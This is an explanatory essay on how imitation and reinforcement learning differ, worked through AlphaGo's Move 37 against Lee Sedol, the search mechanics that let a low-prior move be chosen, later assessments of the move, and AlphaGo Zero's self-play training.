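# Reinforcement learning and superhuman strategies: AlphaGo's Move 37 and what it implies for predicting more capable AI

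## Learning from examples and learning from reward

Machine learning programs get their skill from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, or imitation, the data are examples with answers attached, mostly given by people, and training adjusts the program until its answers match. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program acts without being shown an answer and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things turned out. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in both ways. They first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them further on rewards.

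The two methods can produce different behavior when a program gets better at a task than the people who built it. The best-known case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more of it than the opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, recalls that the program's 37th move in the second game broke a convention that Go players learn as children, and that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo had learned both from people's games and from its own, and the two kinds of learning can favor different moves.

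Both kinds of learning adjust a policy, which is a rule that takes a situation and gives each possible action a probability. In Go, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next words or pieces of words. The rule is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training the policy means changing the weights. The network computes a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, though some probabilities are so small that the action won't occur in practice.

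To illustrate the difference, suppose a position has three possible moves. Strong players choose A 90% of the time, B 9.99% of the time and C 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 games. Over many games, A wins 50% of the time, B 48% and C 60%, so the best move by far is one that people have hardly looked at.

### What imitation copies

AlphaGo's first policy learned by imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, took 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and changed the weights by this rule:

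Δw ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂w

Here s is the position, a is the move that the human player made, p(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that move, and w stands for the weights. The right-hand side is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability increases fastest, and ∝ means that the change in the weights is proportional to it. Regardless of who won the game, the rule makes the human's move a little more likely and, since probabilities sum to one, the other moves together a little less likely.

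In the three-move position, this process stops changing the policy when it plays A 90% of the time, B 9.99% and C 0.01%, which are the human frequencies. A policy that follows them wins 49.8% of its games, the average of the three win rates weighted by how often it picks each move. Another billion human games would make its estimate of the 0.01% more precise but would not raise its win rate.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states this as a proposition. Suppose several experts supply the examples, with one chosen at random to answer for each position, and the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model then reproduces the average of the experts, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. In the example, a player who always chose A would win 50%. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser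 and colleagues), the paper on AlphaGo's successor, says only that expert data "may impose a ceiling".

The caution is justified, because the proposition covers only a model that draws its moves with exactly the probabilities it learned. A user can lower the model's temperature setting, which exaggerates the differences between those probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always takes its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the people in the data. If a player knows the right move but occasionally blunders at random, the vote removes the blunders, and a model trained on that player's moves plays better than the player. If several players are each good in different kinds of position and haphazard elsewhere, the vote pools their skill, because the good move in each position gets more votes than any one of the haphazard moves.

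They tested this on chess by training three models on human games from the website Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1500, above anyone whose games they had learned from, but the 1500 model showed no gain. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with errors added, but that the same relation doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000 players. In the positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves did shrink as the cap rose. For the 1000 model, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a small number of positions.

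Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and the three-move position supports their warning. At low temperature the copy plays A every time, which raises its win rate from 49.8% to 50%, but it stops playing C, which was already rare. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, so it finds the best move only where enough people already play it.

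Looking ahead is another way to get past the examples, because it brings in facts that no example contains. A program that looks ahead tries a move on an internal copy of the game, tries replies to it and replies to those, and compares where the different lines lead. In the three-move position, a pure imitator could play out a thousand games from each move, count roughly 500, 480 and 600 wins, and choose C without changing its policy. Go is too large to explore this thoroughly, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game. Programs therefore use Monte Carlo tree search (search for short), which simulates many continuations and spends most of the effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo's version initially uses the imitation policy to judge which moves are promising. The probability that the policy gives a move before any looking ahead is called the move's prior,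 and a move with a prior of 0.01% initially gets very little of the program's time.

Most simulated lines stop before the game ends, so the program also needs a value estimate, a number for how likely the player to move is to win from a given position. AlphaGo computes it partly with a second neural network, the value network, which learned from 30 million positions paired with the results of the games they came from. A value estimate always depends on how the game is played from there. In the three-move position, the player to move wins 49.8% of the time with the human mixture of moves and 60% with best play. Both numbers are correct, but a program that learned its values only from games played with the human mixture would have no evidence for the 60%.

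### What reward changes

For the second stage of training, Silver and colleagues copied the imitation policy's weights into a new network and had it play whole games. They then changed the weights for each move by this rule:

Δw ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂w × z

The first factor is the same as in imitation, but the move a now comes from the policy itself, and z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rule raises the probability of every move the program made in a game it won and lowers the probability of every move it made in a game it lost, including the good ones. A single game is poor evidence about any single move, and the method works only because, over very many games, good moves appear in won games more often than bad ones do. Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods, where the gradient is the direction of steepest climb.

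The second rule does not depend on how people play. Human habits enter only through the starting weights, and training keeps them only to the extent that they help the policy win. The reward-trained policy beat the imitation policy it had started from in more than 80% of their games, with neither using search. An experiment with AlphaGo's successor separated winning from predicting human moves more clearly. Silver and colleagues trained one network to predict expert moves and another on games it played against itself. Within 24 hours of training, the second network beat the first, though it remained worse at predicting professionals' moves.

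Those games came from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The supply of games is unlimited, and the opponent improves along with the learner. AlphaGo's designers chose each opponent at random from earlier versions of the policy, because a policy that plays only against its current version can become too specialised in beating that one opponent. Self-play also involves no human players, since the program chooses the moves for both sides and the rules determine the result.

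Reward training also has a drawback. The weaker imitation policy guided AlphaGo's search better than the RL policy did. The designers guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. This concentration is easy to see in the three-move position.

### The three moves under reward

Suppose that the policy starts where imitation left it and that training continues on wins and losses. For a softmax policy with a single decision to make, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected push on each action's score:

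push on a = p(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

Here r(a) is the average reward of the action, and r̄ is the average reward of the policy, which is the value of the position under that policy. The term r̄ appears because the actions compete for probability, so raising every score by the same amount would not change the probabilities. The factor p(a) appears because training gives evidence about an action only when the policy takes it.

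| Move | Probability | Win rate | Win rate minus average | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | +0.2 points | +0.00179 |
| B | 9.99% | 48% | −1.8 points | −0.00180 |
| C | 0.01% | 60% | +10.2 points | +0.00001 |

C beats the average by about fifty times as much as A does. But the policy plays A 9,000 times as often, so the first push on A is about 175 times the push on C. (Rewards of +1 and −1 in place of win rates would double every push and leave the ratio alone.)

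The push on C does raise its score, but C's probability still falls, because A's score rises faster and the probabilities must sum to one. If this exact rule keeps running with the step size of 2/5 that Mei and colleagues use, C's probability falls for about two million updates, to roughly 1 in 270,000, while A's approaches 100%. By then B has almost disappeared and nearly every game is an A game, so A is about average, while C is still 10 points better than average. C's probability then grows, very slowly for a long time and then fast, and overtakes A's after about seven or eight million updates.

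Mei and colleagues ran a milder case with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that began with a probability of 5% on the best action and 1% on the second best came close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The policy always does so eventually if it follows the exact rule. Mei and colleagues prove that its shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. For C, c is under four in a million, so the bound is uninformative until there have been hundreds of billions of updates. C actually needs far fewer updates than that, but still a great many.

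### Exploration

A real training run can only estimate the average push from the games it plays. If the policy plays C 1 time in 10,000, a run that reaches this position a thousand times has a 90% chance of never playing C, in which case its data contain nothing to distinguish C from a terrible move. When C does come up, one result reveals little about how good it is. Distinguishing a move that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 50% takes something like a hundred tries, and a hundred tries of C take about a million games, or more, because A's growing probability makes C rarer in the meantime. Learning from reward can produce behaviour that no example contains, but whether training ever finds that behaviour depends on exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not favour in order to learn from their results.

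The policy explores to some extent without any added mechanism, because it draws its moves at random and never gives any move zero probability. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a single repeated choice, the sampled version of the rule tries every action infinitely often and settles on the best one. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence result to any constant step size. Both results describe what happens given unlimited time. In the second paper's simulation, which had four actions that started out equally likely, all ten runs converged when the step size was 1 or 10. After a million steps, one of the ten runs was still stuck at a step size of 100, and three were at 1,000. C and its rivals, unlike those four actions, do not start out equally likely.

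Designers can also encourage exploration, for example by adding a bonus for actions that have rarely been tried or by penalizing policies that put nearly all their probability on one action. Search also provides some exploration during play, since it can test a move that the policy would almost never choose.

Language models run into the same bottleneck. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models only when they produced one particular film quotation word for word. Training raised one model's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9% and another's from 0.5% to 10%. A model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples never learned it. These models differed in more than their starting rates, but the researchers also changed the starting rate directly, using supervised training to raise the 0.5% model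 to 14%. The same reward then raised it to 98.7%.

When the reward gave partial credit for how close the output came to the quotation, the 0.5% model reached nearly 50%. On one competition mathematics problem, a model that began at 4% reached 10% with all-or-nothing reward and 92% with credit for intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviour a model practically never showed before, if the reward is fine-grained and accurate. That seems right, but the credit for intermediate steps came from researchers who already had the solution. Nobody could have designed partial credit for move C, because nobody knew that C was good.

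A discovery of that kind needs either luck and search or a path on which each small step improves the results. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver describes self-play as following such a path. The program keeps trying variations and adopts the ones that win, and over millions of games these "micro discoveries" add up to ideas that people never had. This works when a half-formed version of an idea already wins a few more games, but when that version loses, the process leads away from the idea.

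### Where the reward comes from

In a game, the rules determine the reward. A win counts in a move's favour even if nobody understands why the move is good, which leaves room for C.

In mathematics and programming, a checker can take the place of the rules. A short program compares the final answer with a known one, as in the experiment on the competition problem, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking takes much less skill than solving, so a correct solution earns full reward even if its method is unfamiliar. But comparing answers works only for problems with known answers, and it gives the same reward to a right answer that came from bad reasoning. Tests cover only the cases their writers thought to include.

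No such checker exists for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice. Developers usually ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a separate model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, brings back part of the imitation ceiling. Suppose that strong players had graded the three moves by eye instead of playing the games out. They choose C once in 10,000 games, so most of them would presumably have marked it as a mistake, and training on their grades would have made the model even less likely to play it than imitation did. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so training on their judgements can take a model further than training on their examples, but it is still limited by what the judges can recognise.

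Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect a new generation of AI agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Go gives this expectation some support, but a game of Go has a final score that needs no judge, so the expectation is best supported for tasks that share that feature.

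## Move 37: how AlphaGo chose it and how good it was

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and AlphaGo won all but the fourth. Move 37 came in the second game, on 10 March, in which AlphaGo played Black and so moved first.

### The game in Seoul

Players place stones on the intersections of the grid and never move them afterwards. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds, White adds 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, and the higher total wins.

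Territory is easiest to secure near the edge of the board, because the edge already closes off one side. Players therefore number the lines from the edge inwards. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. Influence is the effect that stones have on the area around them, and it becomes useful later, when the fighting spreads.

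A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, so the defender gets territory along the side and the attacker gets stones that face the middle. A shoulder hit against a third-line stone goes on the fourth line and concedes little territory, but one against a fourth-line stone goes on the fifth and gives the defender an extra row. Move 37 broke the convention that players use a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, according to the interview with Silver that Dharna and colleagues reproduce.

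At move 36 Lee put a stone on the fourth line in a fairly open area on the right side, and AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit on the fifth line. AlphaGo still had moves to make in the lower half of the board, and *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes the Wired reporter Cade Metz describing the move as in essence abandoning a group of stones there. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from the match, describes how people reacted. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently because he thought the move had been relayed incorrectly. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and now advised the team. He had never seen a person play such a move. Lee was out of the room when AlphaGo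 played it, and then needed nearly fifteen minutes to answer.

The move also puzzled AlphaGo's developers. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that Lucas Baker, who was narrating the game for the group there, stopped mid-commentary, and that the group spent the next hour or two guessing at the program's plan.

Lee pushed up beside the new stone, AlphaGo extended towards the centre, Lee played once more nearby, and AlphaGo then turned to the lower left. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written the same day, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016) attributed the shoulder hit's success to an exchange AlphaGo had played at move 15, which professionals usually save for much later. Move 29 supported that exchange, move 37 made the combination work, and Black ended up with ten points of territory there. Lee resigned after 211 moves. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to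 Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that Lee said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading.

### What AlphaGo learned from people and from itself

Silver went to the control room after the game to look up the numbers behind the move. Interpreting them requires knowing what AlphaGo's parts were and where each got its skill. The version that beat Fan Hui, which Silver and colleagues described in January 2016, had four parts, each a neural network or a simpler policy.

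The imitation policy's 30 million positions came from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players with the high amateur ranks of 6 to 9 dan. After three weeks of training, the policy's first choice matched the player's move in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing. The best earlier program reached 44.4%.

DeepMind trained the reinforced policy, the copy that learned from wins and losses, on about 1.28 million games over one day. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move.

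The team trained the value network next. They first used complete human games, but the network memorised who had won each game instead of learning what a winning position looks like. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones, with results counted as +1 or −1. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

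The way these games were generated matters for Move 37. The imitation policy played both sides up to a randomly chosen turn. The program then made one legal move at random, and the reinforced policy played both sides to the end. Only the position straight after the random move went into the training set. In a position with 250 legal moves, a move that people play once in 10,000 times would be picked once in 250. The value network therefore had 30 million examples of what happens after random moves, including many that people would almost never play. Most such moves are bad, but the network could learn that some are not.

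The last part was a small, fast policy trained on another 8 million positions from people's games. It predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large policy. AlphaGo used it to play simulated games to the end.

| Part | Learned from | Job during a match |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | People's games | Sets the prior of each move |
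| Reinforced policy | Self-play | None; it played the games from which the value network learned |
| Value network | Self-play | Half of each evaluation |
| Fast policy | People's games | Finishes simulated games, which supply the other half |

In the published version of AlphaGo, a policy trained to imitate human players proposed moves during matches, because it guided the search better than the policy strengthened through self-play. Self-play contributed the value network, and AlphaGo was stronger when that network was trained on the self-play policy's games than on the imitation policy's. The prior move probabilities and half of every position evaluation still came from policies trained on human games. Popular accounts often omit this reliance on human games, describing AlphaGo as a program that studied them, outgrew them through self-play and then played Move 37 with what it had learned.

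AlphaGo's strength also depended heavily on the priors. On a single machine, it had a rating of 2890. When a much simpler policy supplied the priors and everything else stayed the same, the rating dropped to 2077. On the team's rating scale, a gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins 79% of the time.

AlphaGo's reward depended only on whether it won, not on the margin. It would therefore choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points, which is why commentators sometimes mistook its safe moves for weak ones. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* incorrectly describes the reward as the most territory on the board.

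### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo keeps a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. For each move a, the tree stores three numbers: the prior P(a), the count N(a) of how often the search has tried it, and the average result Q(a) of those tries. Q ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), and 0 is an even game. The search repeats the following four steps, which make up one simulation, as often as time allows.

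1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q(a) + u(a), then does the same in the next position, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. The bonus u(a) is

   u(a) = c × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N(a))

   where c is a constant, set to 5.

2. Expansion. Once the search has tried a move more than about 40 times, the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the imitation policy computes a prior for every legal move there.

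3. Evaluation. The program judges the position at the end of the path in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the fast policy plays both sides to the end of the game, with the result z = +1 or −1. The evaluation is the average of v and z.

4. Backup. The program adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new evaluation.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move at the root, because a high visit count is less likely to be a fluke than a high average value (Q). If that move doesn't also have the highest Q, the program searches for longer.

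The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The prior therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and Q dominates as the visits add up. Averaging v and z also made AlphaGo much stronger. It rated 2177 with only the value network, 2416 with only the simulated games and 2890 with both.

AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov, so brute force is a poor description of how it chose moves.

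### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google, which owns DeepMind, announced after the match that Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Silver found this number in the control room. It is the probability that AlphaGo's model of human play gave to the move, and Silver explained that this probability guides which moves the program considers. It does not measure AlphaGo's confidence in the move or how likely the move was to work.

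The figure is a network's estimate, not a count of how often people play such moves. The published version's 57.0% accuracy measures how often its first choice was right, which is little evidence of how well it estimates the chance of a very rare move. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* treats the figure as the chance that a professional would play there, but the published version learned from strong players on an online server.

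Moves that the model rates at 1 in 10,000 are also less rare than they sound, because one position can have many of them. Suppose that 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each have that probability. The chance that a player picks one of the 200 is then 2%. A player makes about 75 moves in a game, so on that assumption a player would make one or two such moves in a typical game, and many of them would be mistakes. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which led to AlphaGo's only loss in the match.

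The report from the match also describes AlphaGo as knowing that the move would make no sense to people and playing it anyway. AlphaGo's search used two separate numbers for Move 37, the chance that a person would play it and the average result of trying it. The first affected only how soon and how often the search tried the move, and did not otherwise penalize it for being strange.

### How an unlikely move gets through

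The next example is illustrative, and its numbers are not AlphaGo's real ones for game 2. A position has a familiar move with a prior of 0.4 and an unfamiliar one with a prior of 0.0001. Every evaluation of either move comes out at 0, and c is 5. After n visits to the familiar move, with N the total number of visits, its bonus is

5 × 0.4 × √N / (1 + n)

and the bonus of the unfamiliar move, which has no visits yet, is

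5 × 0.0001 × √N

Both expressions contain 5 × √N, so they are equal when 1 + n = 0.4 / 0.0001 = 4,000. The search first tries the unfamiliar move after about 4,000 simulations. If the other moves, which hold the remaining priors, also come out at 0, the search visits them in proportion to their priors and first tries the unfamiliar move after about 10,000 simulations in all.

What happens next depends on the evaluation of the unfamiliar move. The table covers four cases for the two-move version, assuming the evaluation stays the same each time the search repeats it.

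| Evaluation of the unfamiliar move | Chance of winning | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 60% | It becomes the most visited move after about 8,000 simulations |
| +0.02 | 51% | It becomes the most visited move after about 40,000 simulations |
| 0 | 50% | It gets one visit for every 4,000 to the familiar move |
| −0.2 | 40% | It gets a second visit only after about 650,000 simulations |

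In the first case, the familiar move's bonus has shrunk to about 0.03 by the time the search tries the unfamiliar move. A Q of 0.2 easily outweighs this, so the next 4,000 simulations all go to the unfamiliar move, which overtakes the familiar one. In the second case, the gap is narrow enough that the prior holds the unfamiliar move back for a while. In the third, the moves are equally good and the familiar one wins easily because only the prior distinguishes them.

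Luck also matters, since half of each evaluation is the result of a single simulated game. Suppose the value network estimates +0.2 for the unfamiliar move, but the first simulated game ends in a loss. The evaluation is then (0.2 − 1) / 2 = −0.4, and the search doesn't return to the move until it has run about 2.6 million simulations. If 40% of simulated games from that position are losses, this has a 40% chance of happening.

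The published AlphaGo could run many simulations, which made this obstacle less serious. The fast policy could finish about 1,000 games a second on each processor thread, so the single-machine version, with one thread for each of its 48 processors, could finish up to 48,000 a second. At that rate, 4,000 simulations take about a tenth of a second and 2.6 million take a little under a minute. AlphaGo also kept the useful part of its search tree from one turn to the next and continued searching during its opponent's turn.

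The example is even rougher because AlphaGo applied a temperature of 0.67 to its priors before the search used them. By the usual convention, this makes a small prior smaller, so the first visit would come after about 240,000 simulations (around five seconds on the same machine) instead of 4,000.

Move 37 needed a higher estimated action value, Q, than the alternatives to overcome its low prior, but with enough search time a small margin was sufficient. In the two-move example with N simulations, the unfamiliar move becomes the most visited if its Q is higher by about 4/√N, provided that the search has already got past the first visit. For a million simulations, this margin is 0.004, or a fifth of a percentage point in the chance of winning. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues instead that the move must have had a very high Q.

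Bailey also asks whether the program, exactly as it stood before the match, was bound to choose the move. It wasn't strictly bound to, because no two runs of its search are identical. The simulated games involve random choices, AlphaGo randomly rotates or mirrors each position before passing it to the networks, and many threads search at once. If the margin was small, another run from the same position might have chosen a different move.

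### The version that played Lee

The AlphaGo that played Lee differed slightly from the published version. Its policy and value networks were larger and trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, which let it evaluate positions faster. Silver and colleagues list these differences in their later paper on AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games.

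The most important change was to train the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, instead of games that the reinforced policy played without looking ahead. The team repeated this process several times, and each improved value network led to better games, which trained the next one. The estimates that favoured Move 37 came from this process, so self-play contributed more to the match version than to the published one.

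The constants above belong to the version that played Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues describe the later match version as similar in most regards, but they don't give its exploration constant or temperature, or say whether its new self-play games still included a random move. They also don't report how many simulations the program ran before move 37 or how the visits were spread over the candidates. Silver's remark about the human probability guiding the search suggests that the imitation policy still set the priors, but the papers don't confirm this for the match version.

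DeepMind released part of the record in annotated versions of all five games, which include AlphaGo's real-time assessments. The professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang wrote the annotations (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*).

### How good the move was

Two of the people who built AlphaGo have praised Move 37. Silver called it brilliant and said it created a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

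Professional opinion at the time was less uniform. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional (the second-highest rank), called Move 37 a rare and intriguing shoulder hit but thought Lee's answer exquisite. An used the word "brilliant" only for AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159. An also thought that control of the game had changed hands several times before the endgame, which conflicts with Lee's feeling that he was never ahead and with Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo's own estimates were confident from about the middle of the game.

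Later programs can be used to judge Move 37, since they are much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016. The usual choice is KataGo, a free program whose network learned mainly from self-play. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, started with a two-stone advantage when he played three games against it in 2026. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a KataGo review of the game by the analysis site AI Sensei, found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

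David Wu, KataGo's main developer and a strong amateur player, has given a fuller assessment of Move 37 in an online discussion. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The evaluation of the position hardly changes after the move or the two or three that follow. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. Wu concludes that the move did not decide the game, though it did surprise the professionals.

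A strong program's estimate for a position already assumes good play from there, so the best move leaves the estimate about the same and a worse move lowers it. A steady evaluation after Move 37 is therefore what we would expect if the move was good. It also counts against calling the move decisive, since a decisive move would be one AlphaGo could not have replaced. Wu's remark about equally good alternatives is evidence that a more ordinary move would probably have kept Black's chances about the same.

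AlphaGo's win is also weak evidence that move 37 was decisive. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, so it was likely to win this one whatever it played at move 37, which was only one of its more than a hundred moves. It chose every later move with the stone already on the board, and presumably chose moves that made use of it, which would help explain why the stone was in the right place a hundred moves later. No search follows a game for a hundred moves. Wu thinks that the sequences following the shoulder hit were not hard to see, and that the difficulty lay in judging whether the resulting shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu doubts that any player or program could settle that question of evaluation by calculation alone.

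This also weakens the idea that Move 37 was beyond human understanding. Professionals could see what the stone did once it was on the board. Fan Hui first thought it odd but soon called it beautiful, and Silver says players now consider it reasonable. Wu places it on a continuum with the surprising moves of top professionals, which most strong amateurs would not consider in the same position. DeepMind's own people did not treat it as the program's main contribution to the game either. A year later, Lucas Baker (the London narrator) and Fan Hui wrote *Innovations of AlphaGo*, and the new patterns they picked out were two opening sequences from more recent games, not Move 37.

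The more modest claim still holds that AlphaGo found a sound move outside what strong players considered, even though its priors came from those players. If AlphaGo had taken its moves directly from the imitation policy, it would almost never have played there. The rest of the system scored moves by whether they led to wins, and this made AlphaGo choose the move.

We can't tell from the game how much of Move 37 was due to self-play and how much to looking ahead, because AlphaGo used both. In the published version, half of each evaluation came from simulated games in which a policy trained on human moves played both sides, and that half alone might conceivably have favoured the shoulder hit. Silver and colleagues compared value networks across whole games, not in this position.

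KataGo's network, trained mainly on its own games, gives Move 37 a probability of 25% before any search, 2,500 times the 0.01% that AlphaGo's imitation policy gave it. In the formula above, raising the prior from 0.0001 to 0.25 would make the search first try the move on the second simulation instead of after the four-thousandth.

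## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

In October 2017 Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that used no human games. It started with random weights, so its first moves were random, and it learned by playing against itself. Earlier programs that had learned Go mainly through self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level.

The designers also removed the other human knowledge built into AlphaGo. Earlier versions received handcrafted descriptions of each position, but AlphaGo Zero receives only whose turn it is and where the stones are now and were on the previous seven turns. A single network replaces the separate policy and value networks. It outputs p, which gives each move a probability, and v, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 to +1. The search no longer uses a fast policy to play simulated games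 to the end, so it evaluates positions by v alone.

### Search as the teacher

To choose a move in training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations with almost the same search as AlphaGo and counts how often the search tried each move. The counts give a second set of probabilities, π. If the network gives a move 10% and the search spends 400 of its 1,600 simulations on it, then p is 0.10 and π is 0.25. The program picks its moves by π, and at the end of the game it stores every position together with its π and the result z for the player to move, again +1 or −1. Training then changes the network's weights w to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

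l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + 0.0001 × ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual and predicted results. The second is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

The second term trains the policy by imitation. If π is 1 for the move a person played and 0 for every other move, the term becomes −log p(a), the loss used to train AlphaGo's first policy to copy human players. AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to copy its own search instead. Reward enters through the first term, which trains the value output on wins and losses. The search uses that output to compare moves, so it affects the visit counts that the policy learns to copy.

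AlphaGo Zero's training works only if the search plays better than the network that guides it, and in Go it plays much better. Silver and colleagues therefore call search a policy improvement operator, meaning a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Training moves the network towards the stronger policy, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that longer searches kept adding strength in Go throughout the training of a later program.

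The gain disappears if the search is too short. A short search mostly returns the priors it started with (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*), so the policy has little to learn from it.

Learning from search also avoids a weakness in AlphaGo's reinforcement learning, which rewarded every move in a won game, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero runs a search for each move and trains its policy to match the result of that search. It uses the game's outcome only to train its value estimate.

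### Noise at the root

With 1,600 simulations, a search can miss a good move that the network considers very unlikely. In the earlier example, the search first tried a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 10,000 simulations. In AlphaGo Zero, such a move would get no visits, its π would be zero, and training would push its probability down further. The designers therefore mix random noise into the priors of the moves in the current position:

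P(a) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

For every search, the program draws new random values η(a), which sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. The low parameter puts most of the total on a handful of moves. In a position with 250 legal moves, two or three typically get an η above 0.1, so any particular move does so in roughly one search in a hundred.

When that happens, the unlikely move's prior jumps from 0.01% to about 2.5%, and the search first tries it after about 40 simulations. Suppose every evaluation of this move is +0.2, every other move is worth 0, and the exploration constant is 5, as in AlphaGo. The move then gets about 660 of the 1,600 visits, so a single search gives the network a training target of roughly 40% for a move it had rated at 0.01%. Under the pure reward rule, the program would have needed roughly a million games to try such a move a hundred times.

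The example assumes that the value estimate is right. If the first evaluation of the move is poor, the search may not return to it. Wu saw this happen in informal tests while building KataGo, and changed the search so that any move it has tried at the root gets a minimum number of visits. For a move with a prior of 0.025 in a search of 600 simulations, the minimum is about five. Most moves the search tries because of noise are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra visits before training, unless the move turned out to be good.

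AlphaGo Zero also varies its training games by choosing each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to the visit counts. After that, it plays the most visited move.

### Three days and forty days

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the match conditions used in Seoul, with two hours per side. AlphaGo Zero used one machine with four TPUs, Google's neural-network chips, while its opponent used 48.

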